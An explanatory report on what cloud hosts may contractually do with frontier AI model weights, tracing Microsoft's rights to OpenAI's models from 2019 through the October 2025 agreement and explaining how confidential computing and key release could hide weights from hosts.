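# Cloud partners' contractual rights to frontier AI models, and whether hiding the weights from them matters

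## What a cloud host can do with a model, and what a contract lets it do

OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the world's most capable AI models and run them largely on computers that other companies own. Microsoft has supplied data centres to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have supplied them to Anthropic. All three have also invested in the companies they supply, and all three build AI models that compete with their customers' models. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered the five companies to hand over documents about these partnerships. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion, as of January 2025. These figures come from press reports and company statements.

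A company that trains a model (the developer) has good reason to hide it from the company whose hardware runs it (the host), and encryption now offers a workable way to do so. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents this technique as a way to secure both the developer's models and its users' data. But the developer may have signed a contract that entitles the host to the model, in which case the host can ask for what the encryption hides. How much the encryption achieves therefore depends on what the contracts grant, and most of them are secret. FTC staff read many of the documents but anonymised or redacted much of the detail before publication, so readers often learn that "multiple partnerships" contain a term without learning which ones. It therefore matters whether a term is known from a contract, a filing, a company announcement or a press report.

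### What sits on the host's machines

A developer mainly needs to protect a finished model's weights, the billions or trillions of learned numbers that determine its outputs. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can run the model on suitable hardware without asking the developer. Copying the weights costs almost nothing compared with producing them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each.

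To answer a question, a machine combines the user's text with the model's weights in a long series of multiplications, so it needs the weights in readable form. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, says that methods for computing on data without decrypting it are still too immature to run large models. On an ordinary rented server, the weights are therefore exposed to the server's owner, who controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. *Security Model*, by the AI developer Cohere, says that without special protection the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory".

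Hosting takes two commercial forms. A developer can rent machines and run its own service on them, or the cloud company can sell access to the model through a managed model platform, where customers send their requests to the cloud company and pay it directly. Amazon's platform is Bedrock and Microsoft's is Foundry. Google Cloud offers partners' models through Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI.

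These platforms differ in whether the cloud company runs the model or only bills for it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, explains in its *Data protection* that its Bedrock team owns a separate account for each model provider in each region. Once a provider has delivered a model, AWS makes a full copy of the provider's inference and training software in those accounts, which the provider cannot enter. AWS says this protects the privacy of customers' prompts, but it also prevents the developer from directly seeing what happens to its model there. Besides offering Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock, Amazon sells them through Claude Platform on AWS, which, AWS states, Anthropic operates itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic also operates the service on Foundry, in some cases on Microsoft's infrastructure and in others on its own.

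### How a developer hides weights from the machine's owner

Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory while a program works on it. The processor sets aside a protected region, often called an enclave, and bars everything else on the machine from reading it, including the operating system and the hypervisor. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that weights pass through GPU memory as well, so the protection has to extend to GPUs. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement containing fingerprints of the software it has loaded. A remote party can use the attestation to check which program is running in the enclave.

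With key release, a machine must pass this check before it can decrypt the weights. The developer gives the host only an encrypted file of weights. When a machine starts, the enclave sends a key service its attestation and a public key it has just created. If the attestation matches a list of approved programs, the key service encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only that enclave can open it, and sends it back. The enclave then decrypts the weights and starts answering requests. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the host can run the service but cannot read the model or the traffic, though it still controls whether the machine starts and stays up.

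All of this depends on who runs the key service. The easiest option is to use the host's own key service, under an account that belongs to the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this defeats the purpose, because the host has both network and physical access to the service and could bypass its rules. The developer can instead run the service on its own machine, perhaps at a rival cloud, but must then build it and secure the connection. A third option is to run the key service inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. The research institute RAND defines five security levels for model weights, and the two strictest effectively require this option. It is also awkward to build, because some enclaves have no permanent storage.

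Besides the keys, the developer must trust the program that runs in the enclave. If the host alone compiles it, the developer cannot rule out a hidden function that leaks the weights. The two companies can guard against this by each compiling the program from the same source code and comparing the results. The developer must also trust the hardware's signature. Amazon both owns the machines and designs the protection in its Nitro System, so the developer relies on Amazon's promises and on outside reviews of them.

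A key service cannot remove the risk that comes from the operator's physical control of the hardware. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract the keys that sign attestations. Intel and AMD treat such attacks as out of scope because their server protections rely on the operator to keep the building secure. A developer that wants to exclude the operator must therefore still trust it to prevent physical attacks.

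### Four rights under one phrase

When a company announces that it has "rights to" a partner's model, the phrase can cover four quite different permissions.

The right to serve is permission to offer the model's answers to customers. To do this, a host needs only a machine that returns answers, so it doesn't have to read the weights. But a platform may be built so that serving also gives the host a copy of them, for example when the host's own team copies a delivered model into accounts that only the team can enter. A contract that grants only the right to serve can therefore leave the host with a copy of the weights, which it can read unless the developer has prevented that.

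The right to hold a copy entitles the host to possess the weights in usable form, but does not determine what the host may do with them. The right is valuable mostly because the host could keep the model running if the developer went bankrupt or fell out with it, as long as the host still had permission to serve the model.

The right to build on the model covers modifying it, for instance by training it further on the host's own data, and using it to make other models. Further training changes the weights, so someone needs access to them, although the developer could do the training for the host. A host can also make another model by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. This requires only the large model's answers, so the weights can stay encrypted.

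Finally, a contract can give the host the right to learn how the developer prepared the data, designed the architecture and ran the training. Engineers could not easily work out these methods from the weights, and for a host that wants to make its own next model, they may be worth more than the weights of the current one. FTC staff count models, training methods and source code as distinct pieces of intellectual property. They found that multiple partnerships gave hosts access to some of these, with rights to test or commercialise them in certain cases. Much of the knowledge passes through employees, which encrypting the weights does not prevent. At least one partnership provided for employees to work inside the other company, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property.

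Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar distinction when he described what Microsoft could do if OpenAI disappeared. He said Microsoft had the rights to continue the innovation, not just to "serve the product". His remark, reported in the press, does not establish what the contract provided.

### Permission, and the duty to deliver

A licence is permission to use intellectual property within stated limits. It protects the host against a claim that its use was unauthorised, but does not by itself oblige the developer to hand anything over. That requires a separate duty to deliver, under which the developer must give the host a working copy of the weights or other material, usually by a set date and in an agreed form.

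A contract can permit a host to use a model's weights without requiring the developer to supply them. The host then has no clear right to receive the weights, and a developer that keeps them encrypted is not clearly in breach. The host could argue that a licence to hold a copy is useless without one, so the developer must have agreed to supply it. The answer would depend on the contract's wording, so readers can conclude little from an announcement that a host "has a licence" or "has access".

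Suppose a developer trains a model called Heron and signs a contract that gives a host only the right to sell Heron's answers on its platform for five years. The developer supplies the weights as an encrypted file and runs the key service on its own premises. Each server that passes the check receives the key and begins to answer customers. The host gets everything it has paid for, so the encryption does not breach the contract. Switching off the key service could breach it, because servers that restarted would be unable to load Heron and the host would soon have nothing to sell. A careful host would ask for a clause requiring the developer to keep releasing keys.

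Now suppose the contract also requires the developer to give the host, within thirty days of Heron's release, the weights and all the software needed to run them. The host can't run an encrypted file without its key, so a developer that sends only that is in breach on the thirty-first day, however good its security reasons. If the developer complies, the host has a readable copy of Heron in its own storage. The developer may still encrypt the weights on the servers that answer customers without breaching the contract, but this protects Heron only from people who can reach those servers and cannot reach the delivered copy.

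### Who might take the weights

The cloud host itself may obtain the weights while acting within its contractual rights, so it is misleading to call this theft. A developer that doesn't want this to happen has to negotiate a different contract.

A host permitted only to serve a model might also exceed its rights by studying the weights to improve its own models. FTC staff raised the general concern that hosts could use what they learn through the partnerships to build competing products, as something to watch, without claiming that any host had done so. If the weights are stored in readable form in the host's own accounts, misuse takes little more than copying a file, and a developer without access to those accounts would struggle to notice. If the developer holds the encryption keys, the host would have to tamper with its own servers or find a flaw in the enclave. A large cloud company could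 probably manage that, but it would take a deliberate project involving several people, which would be hard to pass off later as a misunderstanding of the licence. Trade secret law may add a further deterrent.

A disloyal employee of the host, perhaps acting for money or for a foreign government, works against both the host and the developer. The most important factor in this case is how many people can reach readable weights or their keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone allowed to edit the access rules of a key management service can, in effect, decrypt the model. Amazon designed its Nitro System to give its own operators no access, wrote that guarantee into its service terms, and had the security firm NCC Group examine the claim. Such a restriction is a real obstacle to a single employee, but it limits the company that set it only as far as the company keeps its promise.

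An outsider who has broken into the host's network usually works remotely and cannot attach a probe to a memory chip. Confidential computing works best against this kind of attacker, because its designers assume that the attacker already controls every machine and storage system outside the enclave. The intruder may still find a bug in the enclave's program, or steal the encrypted file and keep it until the key leaks or the cipher fails. If the developer has delivered a readable copy of the weights under its contract, the intruder can look for that copy instead, which only the host's ordinary security protects.

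## Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models before October 2025

Part of Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI became public through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. He claimed that they had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission for profit and that Microsoft had helped them. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. The exhibits included private emails, text messages and the contract that Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2019.

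The verdict did not settle what that contract means. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and Musk said he would appeal. The documents are also slanted. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, read more than 200 of them before the trial and described the latest batch as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. Microsoft declined to comment on that batch. Executives later testified about the agreements under oath, which made lying risky, but they were also defending their companies.

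### From cheap computing to a licence

OpenAI made Microsoft its main cloud provider in 2016, and Microsoft mainly wanted publicity at the time. Altman had negotiated what he called a "compute donation" worth $50 million over three years, to replace a similar deal with Amazon. An internal Microsoft slide deck listed the expected benefits as a reputation for "thought leadership" in AI, attention for its new GPU servers, and new customers among developers and startups. Nadella told the court that Microsoft had discounted the computing hoping for a marketing benefit, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California.

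Within two years, Microsoft's executives thought they were getting too little from OpenAI. In 2017 OpenAI asked for 10,000 GPU servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft refused because of the cost, and OpenAI took the project to Google. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". A company that supplies only computing power has no claim on what its customer invents, and the customer can take its next project to a rival.

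Microsoft gained a much stronger position in July 2019, when it agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option on a second billion, and became its exclusive cloud provider with a commercial licence to its technology. OpenAI presented the licence as a way to pay for computing without becoming a product company. It said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them, in a passage quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's history of the deal. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do most of the work people do. The "pre-AGI" limit looked minor in 2019 but later caused a good deal of trouble.

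Microsoft wanted OpenAI's technology as well as a paying customer. In June 2019 Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after comparing Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. Gates wanted Microsoft to do the work itself, but Nadella preferred to back OpenAI, whose research on large language models he and Scott found more promising than the alternatives.

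Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so its own AI teams had to go without scarce computing. According to GeekWire, he said at the trial that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development", and that he wanted to be sure it had access to the results while it went on building its own knowledge. In an internal email in April 2022, he had written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft, then a small supplier, for its personal computer's operating system in the early 1980s, and Microsoft later outgrew it.

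Microsoft's 2019 exclusivity right put OpenAI's weights on Microsoft's servers, within its physical reach, and its licence from the same year determined whether it was allowed to use them. Exclusivity also removed one of a developer's usual defences. A developer with several hosts can take its next model elsewhere if it stops trusting one of them, as OpenAI had done with the Dota project, but OpenAI gave up that option by contract in July 2019.

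### The copy of GPT-3

In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had introduced that year. Musk wrote on social media that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The following month Altman texted Musk to defend the deal, and the message became an exhibit in the Musk v. Altman trial. "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products," he wrote, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). He added that OpenAI remained free to release its work itself.

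Altman's statement is direct evidence that OpenAI gave Microsoft a model. A copy that Microsoft could use in its own products must have included the weights, because nobody would call code for training a new version a copy of GPT-3. Altman had no motive to exaggerate, since he was trying to persuade a critic that OpenAI had kept its independence, and admitting that Microsoft had a copy did not help him.

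Altman's text message shows that OpenAI delivered one model in 2020. It doesn't show whether the contract required this, whether Microsoft received the weights in readable form, or whether OpenAI had to deliver later models too.

Microsoft said at the time that the licence gave it unique access to GPT-3's underlying code. MSPoweruser, a news site that covers Microsoft, reported this statement and added that Microsoft could also modify the code, but that addition is the site's own interpretation and deserves less weight. "Code" is also ambiguous, because a spokesperson might mean only the program that runs the model or might include the weights.

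Despite Microsoft's exclusive licence, OpenAI continued to sell access to GPT-3 through its API, a service that lets customers' programs send text to the model and receive its answers. Nadella confirmed in court that OpenAI had kept the right to commercialise its own technology. The licence therefore kept other companies, such as Amazon or Google, from getting the same rights as Microsoft, while OpenAI and Microsoft could compete to sell the model to the same customers.

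OpenAI said it would monitor API traffic and cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harmful purposes, such as bots that flood people with political messages. Microsoft had its own copy, and requests to a copy on Microsoft's servers did not have to pass through OpenAI's service. OpenAI could restrain Microsoft through the contract, but it would have needed Microsoft's cooperation to check that it was complying. A host with its own copy can also put the model into a product on its own schedule and with its own safety checks.

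Encryption could have changed this if OpenAI had insisted on it and the licence had allowed it. OpenAI could have approved the release of the decryption key only to a program that contained OpenAI's monitoring. Microsoft could still have served the model, but only with that program.

Microsoft's executives discussed the perception that the company was "effectively owning" OpenAI, according to internal notes from October 2020 that GeekWire found cited in a court order. Nadella said they needed to give some thought to Musk's point of view.

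### What the later investments added

Microsoft and OpenAI closed a second investment, of up to $2 billion, in March 2021. They did not disclose it until January 2023, when Microsoft mentioned it while announcing a third, of $10 billion. Studies of the partnership that relied on public sources from the intervening period therefore missed this agreement.

OpenAI does not seem to have bargained hard over the second deal. In a February 2021 email, Altman told Microsoft's team that OpenAI was happy to "move significantly from the term sheet" and that he wanted them to be enthusiastic about investing. The email does not show which terms changed, but it suggests that a developer that needs billions of dollars for computing may not bargain hard over who can see its models.

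In court, Nadella described what Microsoft had obtained from the three deals together, so it is often unclear which year it gained each right. He listed OpenAI's "know-how", an exclusive licence to use its technology and make it commercially available, and several streams of income. Musk's lawyers argued in cross-examination that Microsoft had gained more access and control with each deal. Nadella agreed that access to the technology had been central to Microsoft's willingness to invest.

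The know-how would include OpenAI's training methods, and Microsoft could acquire it through staff placed at OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra's account of the testimony, Microsoft had the right to place 20 full-time employees there and would later be entitled to place one for every ten OpenAI employees. At that ratio, a developer with 3,000 staff could have 300 of its host's employees working in its offices.

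The FTC had described such placements without naming the companies that had agreed to them, and Nadella identified one of them in his testimony. A Microsoft engineer who sat with the team training a model could learn which experiments had failed and which data had helped.

The clearest statement about Microsoft's rights to the weights is in OpenAI's announcement of the October 2025 agreement. It said that Microsoft "retains" its rights to model architecture, model weights, inference code (for running a finished model) and fine-tuning code (for training a model further on new data). Microsoft must therefore already have held rights to all four. The announcement is a company's summary of the contract rather than the contract itself, but OpenAI had little reason to overstate Microsoft's rights.

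The mention of fine-tuning code suggests that Microsoft had a right to adapt OpenAI's models, and probably to keep the adapted versions, because selling a finished model's answers doesn't require that code. It is less clear whether Microsoft could also use those models to train entirely new ones of its own. Nadella testified that Microsoft could develop commercial products from OpenAI's technology, and a new model might or might not count as one.

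There is similar indirect evidence that OpenAI passed on its research methods. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* reported that in April 2026 OpenAI said it had set up a process to "no longer transfer frontier research IP", apart from what Microsoft needed for its commercial work. OpenAI probably wouldn't have needed this process if it had never transferred such IP. Companies don't usually share their most valuable secrets voluntarily, so a regular practice of transfer makes a contractual duty likely. But the practice doesn't show how the duty was worded, which would matter a great deal in a dispute. If OpenAI had to provide "access" rather than copies, for example, it might be able to comply by showing documents to Microsoft's engineers on its own premises.

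Microsoft also had financial reasons to keep OpenAI healthy. It earned money from OpenAI's spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, from a share of OpenAI's profits and from its stake in the company. In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the board a projection of a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. A footnote provided for 20 percent annual growth from 2025, which would roughly double that figure within four years. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, had noted in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed the capped return on the investment.

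Microsoft has more to lose than most hosts by misusing its partner's models, since a ruined or hostile OpenAI would stop buying computing from it. This gives OpenAI some protection, but that protection weakens as Microsoft's competing AI products grow.

Even people close to OpenAI did not know what it had promised Microsoft. In May 2023, one of Musk's lawyers arranged to read documents about the partnership at OpenAI's headquarters. Musk wrote in a text message that understanding Microsoft's rights was important, because he feared Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

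### The limit at artificial general intelligence

On paper, the contracts already addressed Musk's fear. OpenAI said publicly that Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, and Nadella confirmed in court that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology once it reached AGI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 2019 contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Willison shows that OpenAI had used almost the same words in its April 2018 Charter, a statement of principles.

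A phrase that works in a statement of principles can be very hard to apply in a contract worth billions. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. A program that outperformed every lawyer and accountant but could not do manual work such as plumbing would meet the definition on some of these measures and fail it on others. It is also unclear whether the system has to outperform an average worker or the best one, and how much human supervision it could need and still be "highly autonomous".

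Because the definition was so loose, it mattered that OpenAI was the one applying it. In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI said that an independent expert panel would "now" verify any declaration of AGI that it made, which implies that no such panel had been needed before. OpenAI could therefore declare that the condition for ending the licence had been met, even though it stood to gain from ending it. Microsoft could presumably have challenged a declaration it thought false in court, but a judge would then have had to decide what counts as most economically valuable work.

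Microsoft seems to have taken the risk seriously. In October 2025 it won the right to models made after AGI, and in April 2026 the companies dropped the clause. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, whose article The Irish Times carried, that Microsoft had given up exclusivity for certainty, "without the fear of them triggering the AGI clause". The source is anonymous and was presenting the deal in a good light for Microsoft, but exclusivity was valuable, and Microsoft would not have given it up to remove a clause it considered harmless.

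Descriptions of the clause differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. In its 2019 statement, OpenAI referred to licensing "pre-AGI technologies", which suggests that Microsoft would have kept its rights to older models but received none to the new one. The Irish Times describes a clause that would have "cut off Microsoft from OpenAI's technology", which suggests that Microsoft would have lost the older models too. A business that runs on those older models would see its products slowly fall behind under the first reading, but might have to shut them down under the second.

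Under either reading, a declaration of AGI could end Microsoft's permission to use a model but could not remove a copy from Microsoft's servers. This problem could easily have arisen, because people may take months to work out what a new model can do. OpenAI might have delivered a model as an ordinary product, decided later that it was AGI, and then had to ask Microsoft to delete it. If Microsoft disagreed with the declaration, it could have kept using the model while OpenAI went to court to stop it.

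If OpenAI had controlled the decryption keys, it could have stopped releasing them on the day of its declaration, and Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, would have had to ask a court for help while its products failed. When a clause is this vague, being able to act first may matter more than having the better legal argument. Encryption would have made it much more practical for OpenAI to exit the licence, even if its declaration was wrong.

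### The board crisis of November 2023

Microsoft's position faced its most serious test on Friday 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had by then put about $13 billion into the partnership, yet it learned of the decision only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, in a call from Mira Murati, whom the board had picked as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, several researchers followed, and over the next few days hundreds of employees said they would leave for Microsoft.

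Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models, including its Copilot assistant, so its customers had reason to worry about OpenAI disappearing. Nadella claimed that, if it did, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". He also told a magazine "We have all the IP rights and all the capability", and said that Microsoft was below, above and around OpenAI.

The American Bazaar reported that he defended these remarks on the stand in 2026, saying he had been trying to tell customers as clearly as possible that they could count on Microsoft. But a chief executive calming customers in a crisis will naturally describe his company's rights as broadly as he can and leave out the exceptions. For example, the AGI limit was still in force when he spoke of having all the rights.

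His claim has two parts, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first, that Microsoft could have kept its existing products running, is quite believable. Altman had said in 2020 that Microsoft had a copy of GPT-3, and OpenAI's later announcement indicates that Microsoft had rights to weights and inference code. With those and its own data centres, Microsoft could have kept answering customers' requests for as long as its licence lasted.

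The second part is that Microsoft could have carried on OpenAI's research, and its actions that weekend are better evidence of this than Nadella's words. By Saturday evening Smith had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could take in Altman and his colleagues. The papers were ready to file on Monday morning. Nadella announced on Sunday night that Microsoft was willing to hire Altman and key members of his team. He later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's staff at about $25 billion, which would have matched their pay and the shares they had been promised.

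That is nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019. If the rights to OpenAI's methods had been enough to continue its work, Microsoft would have had much less reason to consider spending so much on the people who knew how to use them. The documents a developer hands over cover what its staff thought to write down, which is unlikely to include every failed experiment or the judgement an experienced researcher uses to choose which of fifty possible changes to try next.

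Nadella gave a different reason for the plan in his deposition. He said that hiring the staff was not his preferred outcome, but that the worst one would have been for them all to join Microsoft's competitors. So part of the $25 billion would have paid for keeping the researchers away from Google or Amazon. This doesn't weaken the point much, because rivals would have wanted these people for the same knowledge. Microsoft's exclusive licence, which could stop OpenAI from giving other companies rights to its models, could not stop a researcher from taking a job at Google.

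Altman returned within the week under a new board, so Microsoft never had to test what its rights would allow it to do. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that he changed his mind because he feared the upheaval would destroy the company.

The episode also helps explain why a host would want a readable copy of the weights. If OpenAI had kept its models encrypted and run the key service itself, a company with disputed leadership and staff threatening to walk out would have controlled whether Copilot's servers could restart that weekend. Microsoft could have found this intolerable without suspecting OpenAI of bad faith. A developer that wants to keep its keys will have to offer its host some other protection in case the developer collapses, such as a duplicate key held by an independent party that may release it only in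 defined circumstances.

During the crisis, Microsoft had influence beyond its licence rights. While Altman was negotiating his return, he asked Nadella and his colleagues what they thought of possible directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, who had sat on Amazon's board, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had sought his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The board was legally free to do so, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft for its computing and much of its money. Its leaders would also have had to consider that dependence in any dispute over a copy of a model.

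### The veto and the restructuring of 2025

Microsoft could also block some corporate decisions at OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, a contractual right that did not directly concern models. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 describes "Major Decisions" that needed the consent of the subsidiary's investors, including changes to the company's structure, payments to the investors, and any merger or dissolution. Investors voted in proportion to the money they had contributed, and a majority was enough. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so no such decision could pass without its consent.

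Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control over the company, Redmond Magazine (2026) reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. The events of November 2023 support him up to a point. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, which replaced the chief executive without consulting it. But Microsoft's veto over mergers and dissolution strongly protected its licence, because OpenAI could not sell itself to a competitor of Microsoft, or wind up the subsidiary and start again elsewhere, without Microsoft's agreement.

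The veto became much more valuable when OpenAI wanted to change its legal form. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would abandon the structure that capped its investors' returns. Michael Wetter, who worked on acquisitions and investments at Microsoft, testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the planned conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. In September 2025 the two companies signed a memorandum of understanding and gave themselves 45 days to agree on the final terms.

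Under the terms that followed, Microsoft gained rights to models created after AGI, which the 2019 contract had withheld, and its investment returns were no longer capped. OpenAI could not restructure without Microsoft's consent, but this veto was probably not the only reason for the new terms, since Microsoft also gave things up in the same negotiation.

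## The October 2025 agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation controlled by the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft ended up with a roughly 27 percent stake, which the companies valued at about $135 billion, some ten times what it had invested. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI could place new orders with other suppliers without offering them to Microsoft first.

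The contract is secret. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a short summary that OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) posted on their websites in almost identical words. Microsoft also attached the summary, but not the contract, to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a report to the US securities regulator. It "furnished" the summary rather than "filing" it, which spares the company one form of liability for misleading statements. OpenAI may have to publish more if it sells shares to the public, because American companies usually attach their most important contracts to the registration documents, though they can black out sensitive terms. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft of those documents in June 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*.

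### How long each right lasted

Under the new terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products ran through 2032. They now covered models made after AGI, but only "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods ran through 2030, or until a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, if that happened sooner. The companies rewrote several of these terms six months later.

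Exclusivity could also end before 2032. According to the summary, Microsoft's IP rights stayed exclusive until AGI. On an earnings call that week, Nadella said exclusivity would last until AGI or through 2030, as PPC Land's *Microsoft cloud revenue hits $49.1 billion as AI investments accelerate* reported from the transcript. If he was right, Microsoft's licence would have become non-exclusive by 2031 and run for two more years. OpenAI could then have granted Amazon or Google the same rights. Microsoft would have kept any copies it had, but other hosts might have obtained copies too.

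Microsoft also kept exclusivity over OpenAI's API, which OpenAI had to run on Azure except for some customers such as US national security agencies. ChatGPT could run on any cloud. OpenAI could therefore place the same weights with several hosts, as long as hosts other than Microsoft used them only for ChatGPT and the exempt API customers.

The one outright exclusion was OpenAI's consumer hardware. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Nadella said that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's programme for designing its own AI chips. When asked how much, he answered "All of it", and he agreed that consumer hardware was the only IP Microsoft did not get. This fits the summary, in which Microsoft keeps its rights to IP related to data centre hardware and software. But he did not mention that Microsoft's rights to research methods end earlier, so his answer is better evidence of how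 much Microsoft could see in 2025 than of how long its access would last.

Microsoft's access to the chip designs could matter for encryption, since confidential computing relies on the chip. Nadella said Microsoft would first build OpenAI's systems for OpenAI and then extend them for its own use. If OpenAI used its own chips to hide weights from Microsoft, it might depend on hardware that Microsoft had helped assemble. Knowing a chip's design should not be enough to defeat good encryption, but a company that assembles the machines has more chances to tamper with them.

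### The definition of research IP

The companies defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". This included, for example, models that OpenAI intended only for internal deployment or research. The definition excluded model architecture, model weights, inference code, finetuning code, and IP related to data centre hardware and software. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these excluded items.

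The definition covers the material that Microsoft would lose its rights to early. Weights fall outside it, so the 2030 limit did not apply to them.

The definition is still awkward, because a model consists largely of weights. An internal model seems to be research IP because it is internal, but outside research IP because it is made of weights. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who writes about supercomputing, called the terms unclear in his notes on the deal. OpenAI joins the two lists with the words "Beyond that, research IP does not include", followed by weights and the other exclusions. The natural reading is that weights are not research IP unless they belong to an internal model. Microsoft's version lacks the comma after "that", but the sentence is not grammatical on any other reading, so the difference is probably a slip. And if even the weights of internal models fell outside research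 IP, the example of internal models would cover very little.

On this reading, Microsoft had rights until 2030 or verified AGI even to models that OpenAI never planned to sell. A developer may keep a model internal because it is too expensive to run, experimental, or too dangerous to release. The developer would most want to keep the dangerous models on as few machines as possible.

The definition also depends on what OpenAI "intended", which OpenAI could change. After the panel had verified AGI, OpenAI could have trained a very strong model, kept it for its own researchers, and used its answers to train a weaker model for sale. Microsoft would have had rights to the weaker model through 2032 and none to the stronger one. Its new right to models made after AGI therefore covered OpenAI's best work only if OpenAI chose to release it. Keeping a model internal would have lost OpenAI the revenue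 from selling it, while competitors sold theirs.

The companies did not say whether research IP included the code for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Since they named only finetuning code as outside research IP, pretraining code probably counted as a confidential method. The status of training data is less clear because the summary does not mention it. A recipe for choosing and cleaning data is plainly a method, but the data itself is not.

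On the whole, the agreement let Microsoft have what it needed to run and adapt OpenAI's released models through 2032, but its right to the knowledge needed to train a successor from scratch ended earlier.

### Five items, sorted

Suppose OpenAI sells a model called Kestrel and keeps a stronger one, Osprey, for its own researchers. It trained both using a secret method for ordering the training data. It has also written inference code to run Kestrel efficiently, and it sells a pocket device that people talk to. The table shows how the October 2025 terms apply to each item, both if nobody ever verifies AGI and if the panel verifies it on 30 June 2028.

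| Item | Category | Microsoft's right if AGI is never verified | Microsoft's right if AGI is verified on 30 June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel's weights | Model, outside research IP | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Osprey, including its weights | Research IP | Through 2030 | Until 30 June 2028 |
| The data-ordering method | Research IP | Through 2030 | Until 30 June 2028 |
| Kestrel's inference code | Outside research IP | Probably through 2032 | Probably through 2032 |
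| The pocket device | Consumer hardware | None | None |

The date for the inference code is inferred, because the companies said only that Microsoft "retains" its rights to such material and gave no separate end date. A right to use Kestrel through 2032 would be worth much less without the code that runs it, so the two rights probably expire together. The entry for the device covers only the hardware, so Microsoft still has its rights to Kestrel even if the device sends its owner's questions to Kestrel.

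If Microsoft has a readable copy of Osprey when its permission to use the model ends on June 30, 2028, it will still have that copy afterward. The contract may well require Microsoft to delete the copy and let OpenAI verify the deletion, though neither company has said so. If the copy were encrypted, OpenAI could enforce the end date itself by refusing the key to any server that restarted after that date.

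A Microsoft engineer who learned the data-ordering method in 2027 still knows it in July 2028, with or without encryption. The engineer may also have used it, and the summary does not cover whether Microsoft could keep selling a model it trained with the method before its rights expired. Microsoft presumably insisted on that right in the contract, because otherwise a single declaration by OpenAI could have spoiled years of work.

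### The panel that would verify AGI

Under the new agreement, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel had to verify the declaration. Microsoft had good reason to want this check, because verified AGI would end its rights to research IP, its exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

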